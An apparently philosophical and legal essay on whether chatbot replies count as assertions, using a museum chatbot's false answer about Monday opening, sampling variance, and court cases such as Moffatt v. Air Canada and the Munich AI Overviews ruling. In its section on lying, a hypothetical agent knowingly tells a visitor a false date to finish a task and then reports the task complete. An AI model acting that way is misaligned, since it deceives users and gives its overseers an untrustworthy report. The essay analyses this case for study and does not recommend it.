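The evaluator could now count several things as the model's claim about Mondays. The choice affects whether the samples contradict one another, what could be retracted, and what happens to the claim when the visitor presses "regenerate", which usually discards the reply and generates a new one.

| Candidate | The claim in this case | Do "open" and "closed" contradict each other? | What is there to retract? | What does "regenerate" do? |
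|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text this visitor saw | Open | Yes, they are two incompatible claims | The sentence in the window | Produces a further claim |
| The most frequent answer | Closed | No, because "open" was never the claim | Nothing | Draws again, and will probably show the real claim |
| The whole distribution | Mostly closed, possibly open | No, both come from one state of uncertainty | No single sentence; the proportions would have to change | Shows a little more of the distribution |
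| The answer best supported by internal states | Closed, if the model represents the museum as closed | "Open" conflicts with the model's state, not with another claim | Nothing, but there is a slip to correct | Gives the words another chance to match the state |
| The answer after reasoning | Closed, if the reasoning finds the current page | The considered answer overrides the quick one | The quick answer | Starts new reasoning, which may end differently |

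The most frequent answer is worth reporting as a description of a model's tendencies, but it is odd to call it the model's claim to this visitor. If it were the claim, the chatbot would have nothing to retract, because eight other people would have been told something else if they had asked. A company could make the most frequent answer the claim by having its system draw ten samples and display only the most common one, but that answer would then also be the text the visitor saw.

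*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an account of belief that fits with treating the whole distribution as the claim. It defines a model's *credence* in *p*, or degree of belief, as the probability that the model assents when asked whether *p*, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. Estimated from the ten samples, the chatbot's credence that the museum is open is 2/(2 + 7), or about 0.22. A model can still be inconsistent on this account if its credences conflict. If the evaluator asks whether the museum is *closed* on Mondays and the credence comes out at 0.5, the two credences add up to about 0.72, but they should add up to 1 for anyone who aims at the truth. The paper applies that standard to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, not to those that have only learned to predict text.

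Shiller gives a reason to be cautious about treating a model's probabilities as its confidence. A model trained on mostly libertarian and some socialist writing might continue "taxation is" with "theft" most of the time and "just" occasionally. That split could reflect who tends to write such sentences rather than any doubt about taxation. Fine-tuning for truthfulness weakens this worry about the museum's chatbot but doesn't remove it. Even if 0.22 is the chatbot's degree of belief, a degree of belief isn't a claim, and the visitor read only "Yes", with no estimate attached.

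Researchers disagree about whether split answers reveal an underlying belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But a steady credence of 0.22 would also produce incompatible answers, in roughly the same proportions every time, just as a biased coin produces a steady proportion of heads. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar idea by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checking whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were good enough that Smolin and Wilder consider it useful to describe those models as having beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise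 holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does, but warns that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals.

Even a perfect method for finding a model's beliefs wouldn't identify its claims. If a guard believes the museum is closed but tells a visitor it is open, the guard has claimed that it is open. If speakers could claim only what they believed, nobody could make an insincere claim.

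The answer given after reasoning has a better case for being the claim, because the model is more likely to have considered the evidence. The AI researcher Owain Evans, writing about GPT-4 and Claude 3, suggested that a model that answers immediately is mostly drawing on answers people gave in its training text, weighted towards the more truthful sources. Any reasons it gives afterwards did not cause the answer. When it reasons first, the reasoning is more likely to produce the answer, though not always. Many chatbots now reason before they reply, so the considered answer is the one the user sees. When a chatbot has answered without reasoning, the considered answer is only what it would have claimed. It is still answerable for the answer it gave, just as a guard who gets the day wrong is answerable for the mistake even if a moment's thought would have prevented it.

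### A slip, a change of mind and a lot

People also sometimes say things that don't match their settled view. A guard who knows the museum is closed on Mondays might say "open" by a slip of the tongue, then see the visitor's surprise and say "Sorry, I meant closed." Most of us would call this a correction and wouldn't think the guard had ever believed the museum was open. If the model's internal states favoured "closed" but the sampler drew "Yes", the false reply looks rather like such a slip.

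But a guard who misspeaks doesn't usually go on to recommend galleries for a Monday visit. A chatbot builds on its own earlier words, so after "Yes" it may add Monday's opening times and suggest a quiet hour to come. Reasoning models can correct such mistakes, but the one-line reply leaves little room for that. The comparison with a slip therefore fits the single sampled token better than the text the model then built on it.

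A change of mind requires an order of events. The guard thought one thing on Friday, saw the new timetable on Saturday, and thinks another now. The ten samples have no such order, because each starts from the same question and none depends on the others. For the same reason, a visitor who presses "regenerate" and gets "closed" hasn't changed the chatbot's mind or made it withdraw anything. If the visitor instead replies that the leaflet lists Monday as a closing day, and the chatbot agrees, the chatbot can respond to its first answer because that answer is part of the conversation.

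Finally, suppose a museum guard answers each visitor by drawing one of ten cards, seven marked "closed", two "open" and one "don't know". If the museum is closed and the guard draws an "open" card, the guard has told that visitor that the museum is open, and showing the other nine cards would be no defence. Choosing an answer at random is irresponsible, but the answer is still an assertion.

So the text the visitor saw is the best candidate for what the visitor was told, provided the chatbot or the museum asserted anything at all. The other candidates describe what the model tends to output, believes or would conclude. Sentences of the form "the model claims *p*" don't make clear which is meant. This is rarely a problem with "the guard claims *p*", because people's answers usually vary less.

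### A true answer that could easily have been false

Most visitors in the example read that the museum is closed, which is true. On the knowledge norm, that answer is proper only if it expresses knowledge. Many philosophers think knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning roughly that the person couldn't easily have been wrong in forming the belief as they did. This explains why someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, since a glance a few minutes later would have misled them.

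A visitor who reads "closed" had about a one-in-five chance of reading "open" instead, and would have believed it just as readily. The visitor's belief is therefore true but unsafe. Whether the model knows is a separate matter. A guard with a tic that makes him say "open" one time in five may still know that the museum is closed. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* considers the idea that a sentence passes on knowledge if an information state reliably causes it. On this view, the guard has the knowledge but can't reliably pass it on, and the chatbot may be in the same position.

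It is harder to say how rare the false answers must be. A sampler nearly always leaves some tiny probability of a false answer. That alone shouldn't rule out learning from a chatbot, because people make slips too and we still learn from what they say. A false answer with a one-in-a-million chance could not "easily" have occurred. But someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't seem to know that it has lost, and a sampler's false answer is much like a winning ticket, since neither requires a malfunction. Philosophers haven't settled the lottery case, so they are unlikely to agree on a threshold for chatbots.

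Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an answer safe, because the visitor could easily have worded the question differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed the sampler's randomness and gave 13 models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy barely changed, because gains and losses cancelled out. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% when scored on its most frequent result across wordings. But those two results differed for 14% of the questions, and for 30% the wordings produced a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Across all the models and tests, the highest figures were 23% and 47% respectively. These models are no longer new, and within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and those that reasoned first were more consistent,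 though not fully.

Faghih and colleagues contrast the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording with the share it gets right in at least one. They describe the second share as the model's latent knowledge. Only the first comes close to measuring safe answers. The second is too high, especially for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guessed about Mondays would eventually guess right in one of the wordings.

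An irrelevant remark can also change an answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test this by putting neutral sentences in front of a question, a method they compare to cross-examination. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 followed a remark that artists may release an EP in any year. They took 30 samples with such additions and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted. On short factual questions, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer was the more stable about 82% of the time, averaged over 16 models. The figure was 79% when the question was just repeated, and asking the models how confident they were did no better than chance. On school statistics questions, the figure for the new test was only 60%, and many of the wrong answers were perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues accept that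 a model can be consistent and still wrong, and the copied page of old opening hours is an ordinary example of this.

### What an evaluator should record

"The museum's chatbot claims that the museum is open on Mondays" could mean that the chatbot gave this answer once, that it usually does, or that it does so after reasoning. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by reporting, for example, that in ten samples at temperature 1, without reasoning, the chatbot answered "closed" seven times, "open" twice and "don't know" once.

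So that others can check that report, the evaluator should keep the full texts, the exact question, and everything else in the model's input, including the museum's instructions and any records the system retrieved. The report should also give the date, the model version, the sampler settings and the rule for grouping answers. The settings should match the ones visitors get. In the invented example with six opening tokens, the chatbot would always answer "open" in a test at temperature zero, while most visitors to a site running at temperature 1 would read the opposite.

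A single summary figure is useful for comparing questions, as long as the counts are reported with it. Besides the entropy, an evaluator could give the share of sample pairs that agree. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this share to measure how consistently models turn written requirements into formulas. Among the ten Monday answers, 22 of the 45 pairs agree, or 49%.

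Ten samples are enough to show that the answers vary, but not to measure how often each answer occurs. Two "open" answers in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56% (95% confidence interval). A chatbot that says "open" one time in five will give no "open" answers in ten samples about 11% of the time. Important questions therefore need more samples, and the evaluator should count rewordings separately from repeats because they test different things. The evaluator should also use separate columns to record whether the answer is true and any evidence from the model's internal states.

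None of these figures can replace the record of an actual conversation. If a visitor complains about a wasted journey, the museum needs to know which answer that visitor saw, and the seven correct answers in the evaluator's test don't change what the visitor saw.

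## Who answers in law for what a chatbot says

A visitor could take a screenshot of the museum chatbot's false reply about Monday to court and ask for the train fare back. A judge might then have to decide whose statement the reply was, whether a reasonable reader would have taken it as fact, and whose knowledge or carelessness counts. Courts in Canada, Germany and the United States have answered some of these questions about real chatbots, though rarely all three in one case.

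### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. An employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

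Moffatt went without a lawyer to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. That requires a claimant to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

- *Duty of care:* Air Canada owed one to Moffatt because it was selling Moffatt a service.
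- *A false or misleading representation:* the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- *Negligence:* the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It couldn't explain why customers should trust the linked page more, or why they should check one part of its website against another.
- *Reasonable reliance:* Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
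- *Loss:* Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The damages were $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". This was odd, since companies are often liable for what their agents tell customers. In paragraph 27 of the decision, Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

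This reasoning treats the chatbot more like a sign than a spokesperson. The tort required Air Canada to have made the representation, and Rivers evidently thought it had. But Rivers did not explain how a company makes a representation through a chatbot, or consider whether the chatbot itself had said anything.

The decision is also weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman complains that the tribunal gave little explanation of why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and does not seem to have relied on a disclaimer. A company that could show careful training and testing might have a better defence. Sookman adds that, according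 to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not built with AI. If so, a person probably wrote the misleading sentence, and the case is more like a museum chatbot that repeats an old page than one that fills in missing information.

A visitor to a free museum might not win on the same grounds. Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and someone who asks the museum about its opening days hasn't bought anything.

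### Whose statement it was

A German case comes closer to involving a reply that nobody wrote. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine practice, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were. Asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that doesn't exist. The practice had never claimed this on its website, although it had advertised the specialist qualifications of other doctors there.

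A consumer association sued Aesthetify, which argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human decided on any particular answer. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument. It accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but held that the practice had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the practice had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court therefore regarded the chatbot as a technical means the practice used to communicate with patients, not as a third party.

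DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like static content. That fits the results, but the Hamm court left open whether a company is also responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions, a problem that a static page doesn't have. The Hamm ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

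The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews goes further, because it concerns answers about other people's businesses. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It stated that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. Six days later, the same search produced a different text with similar accusations. The model had apparently mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source that the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about another business, which didn't mention the publisher.

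Google told the court that these claims were not its own because it only displayed other people's information automatically. It said it was therefore liable at most for failing to act once somebody had pointed out an obvious violation, which is roughly the protection German law gives ordinary search engines. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, held that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. The overviews answered searches with new wording, structure and advice, and they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

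The court also gave a practical reason. The publisher could not sue the linked websites over accusations they had never made, and if Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false accusation that took some work to disprove. This is a good reason to make Google answer for the overviews, but it applies whether or not anyone asserted anything.

Google responded publicly that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That doesn't answer the court's main point, that the connection between the publisher and the other companies didn't appear on any of the linked pages. The ruling is an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but doesn't award damages, and Google announced in June that it intended to appeal, as Xpert.Digital's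 *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reported.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend because courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had already moved toward holding companies responsible for what their AI systems say, under different branches of German law. He concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public "now owns what that system says". That seems premature, because one of the rulings can still be appealed to the highest civil court and another is only provisional. But the German courts agree that a company can't avoid responsibility for an output merely because no employee chose it.

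### Whether a reader would take it as fact

A false sentence damages someone's reputation only if readers might believe it. The outcome of *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025, depended largely on this point. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output wrongly described a radio host, Mark Walters, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial because it thought the evidence could not support his claim.

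In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling on a similar suit, Adams (2026) describes Google's account of the Georgia court's reasoning. The Georgia court asked whether the context would have misled a hypothetical reasonable reader, and whether the actual reader believed the output. OpenAI won on both points. It had warned in its terms and in the chat window that ChatGPT could produce false information, and the journalist had received a reply that ChatGPT could not open the link to the lawsuit. The journalist soon checked the accusation and never published it.

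The court also took the disclaimers as evidence that OpenAI had not been reckless about the truth. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT for research while knowing that it could hallucinate. This argument failed because he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

A standing notice doesn't make every output harmless, just as a newspaper couldn't escape liability by printing "may contain errors" at the foot of each page. The specific warnings in the journalist's conversation, and the fact that he could and did check the accusation, are better reasons for the result.

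The German courts were less willing to expect readers to be skeptical. Google argued in Munich that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I compared these users to people who read only the headlines on a front page. German courts hold publishers liable for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. An AI overview also makes sense on its own, and the ones in this case contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The Hamm court similarly doubted that a medical practice would put a chatbot on its website if patients distrusted its answers.

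These decisions are compatible, since an overview that looks like a finished answer differs from a long chat with repeated warnings. The judges come close to asking whether an output has assertoric force, but from the reader's point of view. The Munich court said explicitly that what counts is how an unbiased and sensible audience would understand a statement, not what its author meant. By that test, "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" is a statement of fact when it appears on the museum's own website.

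### Whose knowledge or fault counts

In October 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for spreading lies about him "through its AI products" (Starbuck 2025, *Complaint*). He listed 22 outputs of Google's models from August to October of that year. They contained invented sexual assault accusations, criminal convictions and an ex-wife, as well as the claim that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

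On 24 July 2026 the judge, Adams, refused Google's request to dismiss the suit, deciding only that Starbuck had alleged enough for the case to continue. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether success is possible. The ruling did not settle whose statements the outputs were, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its request that an AI output "can be defamatory". Adams also left Google's disclaimers for later, because there was no evidence yet about what they said or who had seen them.

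Starbuck will probably have the most trouble proving "actual malice". A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the particular people responsible for the publication. But probably nobody at Google read any of the 22 outputs before a user did. Starbuck's best answer is that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all of the outputs he is suing over. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same false claims and that the responsible people had read the letters and then done nothing.

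Starbuck also relied on reported outputs from Google's AI, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams allowed the allegations to stand for now, because the AI might have access to its own design and might have described it correctly. These outputs are probably very weak evidence, because Šekrst found that models' descriptions of themselves don't depend on the states they purport to report. Adams also didn't treat them as admissions by Google, which they would be if every output were simply Google's own statement.

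The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which computer programs had made contracts with no person involved at the time. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were based on a mistake, but to win on that ground it had to show that B2C2 had known about the mistake. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of B2C2's programmer, at any time from writing the software until the trades took place. The programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, but had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won.

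This rule suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, and the Singapore court linked it to such programs. Barry Sookman's textbook similarly finds the intention the law requires in how people program and use the computer. The rule is much harder to apply to a language model, because no one wrote an instruction that produces the sentence about Monday. The developers know only that some outputs will be false, and in *Walters* such general knowledge was not enough to show malice.

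Notice from the person harmed removes much of this difficulty. Suppose Peter Lund, the curator, writes to the museum that its chatbot describes him as a convicted fraudster. If the staff read his letter and leave the chatbot unchanged, they know what it is telling visitors and that it is false. A court could find them at fault without establishing anyone's state of mind when the model produced the sentence.

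Some remedies don't require fault. LG München I noted that a court can order someone to stop interfering with another's rights even if they were not to blame for the interference. Google pointed out that the overviews had since changed, but the court found this insufficient because the algorithms might produce the old text again and Google had not made a binding promise to prevent it. Giving later users a better answer therefore didn't count as withdrawing the earlier ones.

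### A false statement or a defective product

A lawsuit can also treat the chatbot as a faulty product, in which case it may not matter whether anyone made a statement. Courts distinguished products from statements long before chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms after relying on the book and becoming seriously ill. A US appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the rules on defective products didn't make the publisher liable for them. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges thought a chart was more like a compass than a book. Their reasoning is close to the philosophers' distinction between believing a speaker and relying on an instrument.

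If a chatbot identifies a poisonous mushroom as safe, a legal claim could concern either the statement or the product. A claim about the statement would depend on whether the developer misinformed the user, and perhaps on whether it was careless. A product claim would depend on whether the developer could reasonably have made the system safer, for example by having it refuse to identify mushrooms for eating.

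In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's outputs were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that they were speech, and let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Google, by contrast, told the Munich court that the overviews were not its claims. AI companies can benefit from calling outputs speech in one lawsuit and disowning them in another, so their arguments in court are poor evidence of what outputs are.

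A new European Union directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it might help the person who ate the mushroom. It wouldn't cover the museum visitor's train fare or the publisher's reputation. For those, a claimant must still rely on rules about statements or carelessness.

### Responsibility without a speaker

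Being legally liable for a statement is different from having asserted it. A newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter from a reader, even though the reader made the accusation. A witness who lies in court asserts something, but in many countries nobody can sue the witness for defamation. So we can't infer from the Air Canada decision alone that the airline asserted the false refund rule, or from OpenAI's victory in *Walters* that nobody asserted that Walters was accused of embezzlement.

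The Munich ruling seems to be the best legal evidence that a company can assert things through an AI, since the court called the overviews Google's own statements, but two details weaken it. The order forbids Google to make "and/or" spread the accusations, so it applies whether or not Google is the one making them. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinions in the overviews came from an algorithm, not from a conviction that anyone had formed. If assertion is the expression of a belief, this reasoning comes close to implying that Google didn't assert those opinions. On the commitment account, the reasoning is consistent with calling the overviews Google's own statements, because a speaker can be answerable for a claim that nobody believes.

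The rulings are more helpful to the proxy view in answering several of its critics, who think that an organisation can't assert a sentence that no person chose or intended to convey. The Hamm court considered almost the same objection but still treated the chatbot's answers as the practice's own conduct. A philosopher can reply that "conduct" is a looser notion than assertion. But on Ludwig's account, a spokesperson's words commit an organisation partly because people collectively accept that they do, and court decisions can help to create that acceptance. If businesses start to expect liability for what their chatbots tell customers, and customers start to rely on this, the text in a museum's chat window may count as the museum's own statement even if it did not before.

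That argument is stronger for a museum's chatbot than for a search engine, since few readers of the Munich overview would have thought that Google's management had an opinion about a local publisher. Google's control over the system is a good reason to make the company remove the accusations, but control alone doesn't mean that Google asserted them, just as it doesn't mean that a thermometer maker asserts the temperatures its thermometers show.

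No court in these cases held that the chatbot made the statement. This is weak evidence against the view that chatbots make assertions of their own, because a chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it. Legislators could change that. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A customer misled by such a firm's chatbot could then sue the firm, even if no person managed it. But maritime law has long let people bring claims against ships, and no one thinks ships make promises, so being able to sue the firm wouldn't show that its chatbot had asserted anything.

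## What each view implies about lying and blame

A company can owe damages for a false statement even if nobody lied. A visitor who complains that the museum's chatbot *lied* is making a more serious accusation. On a common definition, lying means asserting something one believes is false, with the intent to deceive the hearer. If nobody asserted that the museum is open on Mondays, nobody lied about it, even if the chatbot's words misled the visitor.

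Deception is broader than lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that athletes deceive opponents with feints, and that people can deceive by leaving things out. The paper defines lying more loosely than is common. The speaker must make a false claim without believing it, but need not intend to deceive anyone.

### Three false replies

Suppose three visitors read "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays", each for a different reason.

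The museum may have ordered the falsehood to bring customers to its café, which opens every day. In that case, it told the chatbot that the galleries close on Mondays but instructed it to tell visitors they are open. Or the chatbot may have invented the answer because the museum's records don't mention Mondays.

The last reply comes from an agent that has to move visitors from a cancelled tour to new dates, and only Monday has free places. The agent has read that the museum closes on Mondays, and a probe of its internal activity marks the reply as false, but the agent sends it anyway. The visitor accepts the new date and the agent reports the task as complete, although nobody at the museum wanted visitors rebooked for a day when it is closed.

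| View | The museum ordered it | The chatbot invented it | The agent used it to finish a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots assert | Lied: the chatbot, on orders. To blame: mainly the museum. Owes a correction: both. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the chatbot for guessing, and the museum if careless. Owes a correction: both. | Lied: the agent. To blame: the agent, and the museum if careless. Owes a correction: both. |
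| Proxy assertion | Lied: the museum. To blame: the museum. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody, unless a proxy can lie on its principal's behalf. To blame: the museum or developer, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum. |
| Assertion requires sanctions | Lied: the museum, through the chatbot. To blame: the museum. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum or developer, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum. |
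| Proto-assertion | Lied: the museum, if the chatbot was its proxy. To blame: the museum. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum, if careless. Owes a correction: mainly the museum. | Lied: nobody in the full sense; the agent did something like a toddler's first lies. To blame: mainly the museum or developer, if careless. Owes a correction: mainly the museum. |
| Fictionalism | Lied: arguably the museum, using the chatbot as a prop. To blame: the museum. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum, though it has no claim to retract. | Lied: only the character in the make-believe. To blame: the museum or developer, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum, as before. |
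| Outputs lack meaning | Lied: arguably the museum, whose intention could give the words a meaning. To blame: the museum. Owes a correction: the museum. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum, though it has no claim to retract. | Lied: nobody. To blame: the museum or developer, if careless. Owes a correction: the museum, as before. |

The views largely agree that the museum lied when it ordered its chatbot to tell visitors something false. Even a fictionalist can say this, because people use make-believe to convey things about the real world. For example, someone who deliberately tells a traveller that a town is on the wrong part of the Italian "boot" has lied about where the town is. Those who think chatbots assert would add that the chatbot lied too, like a receptionist who obeys a dishonest manager. If the museum had instead convinced the chatbot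 that the galleries open on Mondays, the chatbot would have repeated the falsehood without lying.

Nobody lied in the invented reply, but on the proxy view this is true only because lying requires an intention to deceive. The museum knows that it closes on Mondays, so if it asserted through its chatbot that it is open that day, it asserted something it believed to be false. If lying didn't require an intention to deceive, the museum would be lying whenever its chatbot made a mistake about the museum's own affairs, which is absurd. Proxy theorists therefore have a good reason to keep that requirement.

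The views differ most about the agent. If it can make assertions and its internal state counts as a belief, its reply looks very much like a lie, since the plan works only if the visitor believes it. On the proxy view, the museum made the claim without intending to deceive, while the agent appeared to intend to deceive but made no claim. So nobody lied, although an employee who did the same would obviously have lied. Green and Michel's example of a tax official who invents a debt, and thereby lies on the state's behalf, suggests a way to avoid this result. But it requires the agent to have beliefs and objectives of its own, a topic many proxy theorists hoped to avoid.

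### Duties owed to one hearer

In all three cases, somebody seems to owe the visitor a correction that they don't owe the public. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from duties of this kind. A *responsibility gap* occurs when people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody qualifies. Matthias, who drew attention to such gaps in 2004, gives the example of a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned to do.

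Some philosophers reply that this was just an accident and that nobody has to be responsible for it. Löhr thinks that reply doesn't work for speech, because if nobody owes the hearer anything, it is unclear whether the chatbot made a statement at all.

Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap* and argues that treating the chatbot as a company's proxy doesn't close it. Löhr grants that if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, because Alexa only mediated the order, as a lawyer might. On this view, Amazon is also responsible for racist remarks and for a device that keeps making mistakes after it should have learned better, but not for the ordinary mistakes of a device that is still learning. We must therefore either deny that chatbots speak or, as Löhr prefers, widen our notion of responsibility to include them.

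The first option is less of a problem than Löhr suggests. Löhr warns that if chatbots don't speak, we have no language for what they do, but people already have ways to talk about words without a speaker. They say that a clock "says" 3:42 without thinking that it has a duty to be right, and they can report that a chatbot displayed a sentence or that a visitor relied on it. These descriptions are clumsy in a long conversation, but their meaning is clear.

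People may not have to choose between these views. The lecture *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* distinguishes one "language-game" in which a model's output counts as speech from another in which it doesn't, and holds that neither is more correct. This fits how people talk, but it is less helpful in a dispute. A museum could invite visitors to "ask our assistant anything" and then, when one of them complained, switch to the game in which the assistant's answers don't count as speech.

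Widening responsibility may mean only that the chatbot ought to correct its mistake when the visitor points it out. Chatbots can do that, and expecting it requires no new theory of blame, but the chatbot can't refund a train fare. If widening responsibility means that the visitor may resent or punish the chatbot, we again have to ask whether it has anything to lose. Companies might also use the chatbot's responsibility to reduce their own, much as Air Canada seemed to do. A wider notion of responsibility would have to include the chatbot without releasing anyone else.

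The best reply to Löhr is still that an organisation can owe a correction to a particular person. A bank that sends a customer the wrong balance owes that customer a correction, even if a computer wrote the letter and no employee saw it.

Löhr could answer that the museum can't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong day, just as Amazon can't explain why Alexa failed to buy a product it had promised to order. But this confuses a request for evidence with a request for a causal explanation. If a visitor asks "Is that true?", the museum has plenty of evidence about its Monday hours, even if it can't answer "Why did it tell me that?" The museum may be equally unable to explain the mistake of a guard who has since left, but it can still give the visitor the correct day.

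The reply is weaker for general-purpose assistants. If ChatGPT gives a user a false account of Richard III, OpenAI has no position of its own to correct. OpenAI may owe its users a reasonably reliable product, but it owes that to all of them, not to the person who got the wrong answer in particular. So Löhr has identified a gap, but it is much narrower than the paper claims and doesn't include the museum.

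Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects this picture and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. This fits the agent's false reply fairly well. The museum chose the agent and gave it a task that it could complete only by misleading someone, and the developer trained it. The difficulty may be dividing the blame between them. But even if many people are to blame, it doesn't follow that any of them owes the hearer an answer, so Löhr could accept much of what Kiener says.

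### Whether chatbots bullshit

If the chatbot that invented Monday opening didn't lie, its statement may be better described as bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them. A bullshitter doesn't care whether their words are true and hides what they are doing, which a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* calls their "enterprise". For example, a museum guide who knows nothing about a painting might make up a story about it to seem learned. Even if the story happens to be true, the guide deceives the visitors by pretending to inform them.

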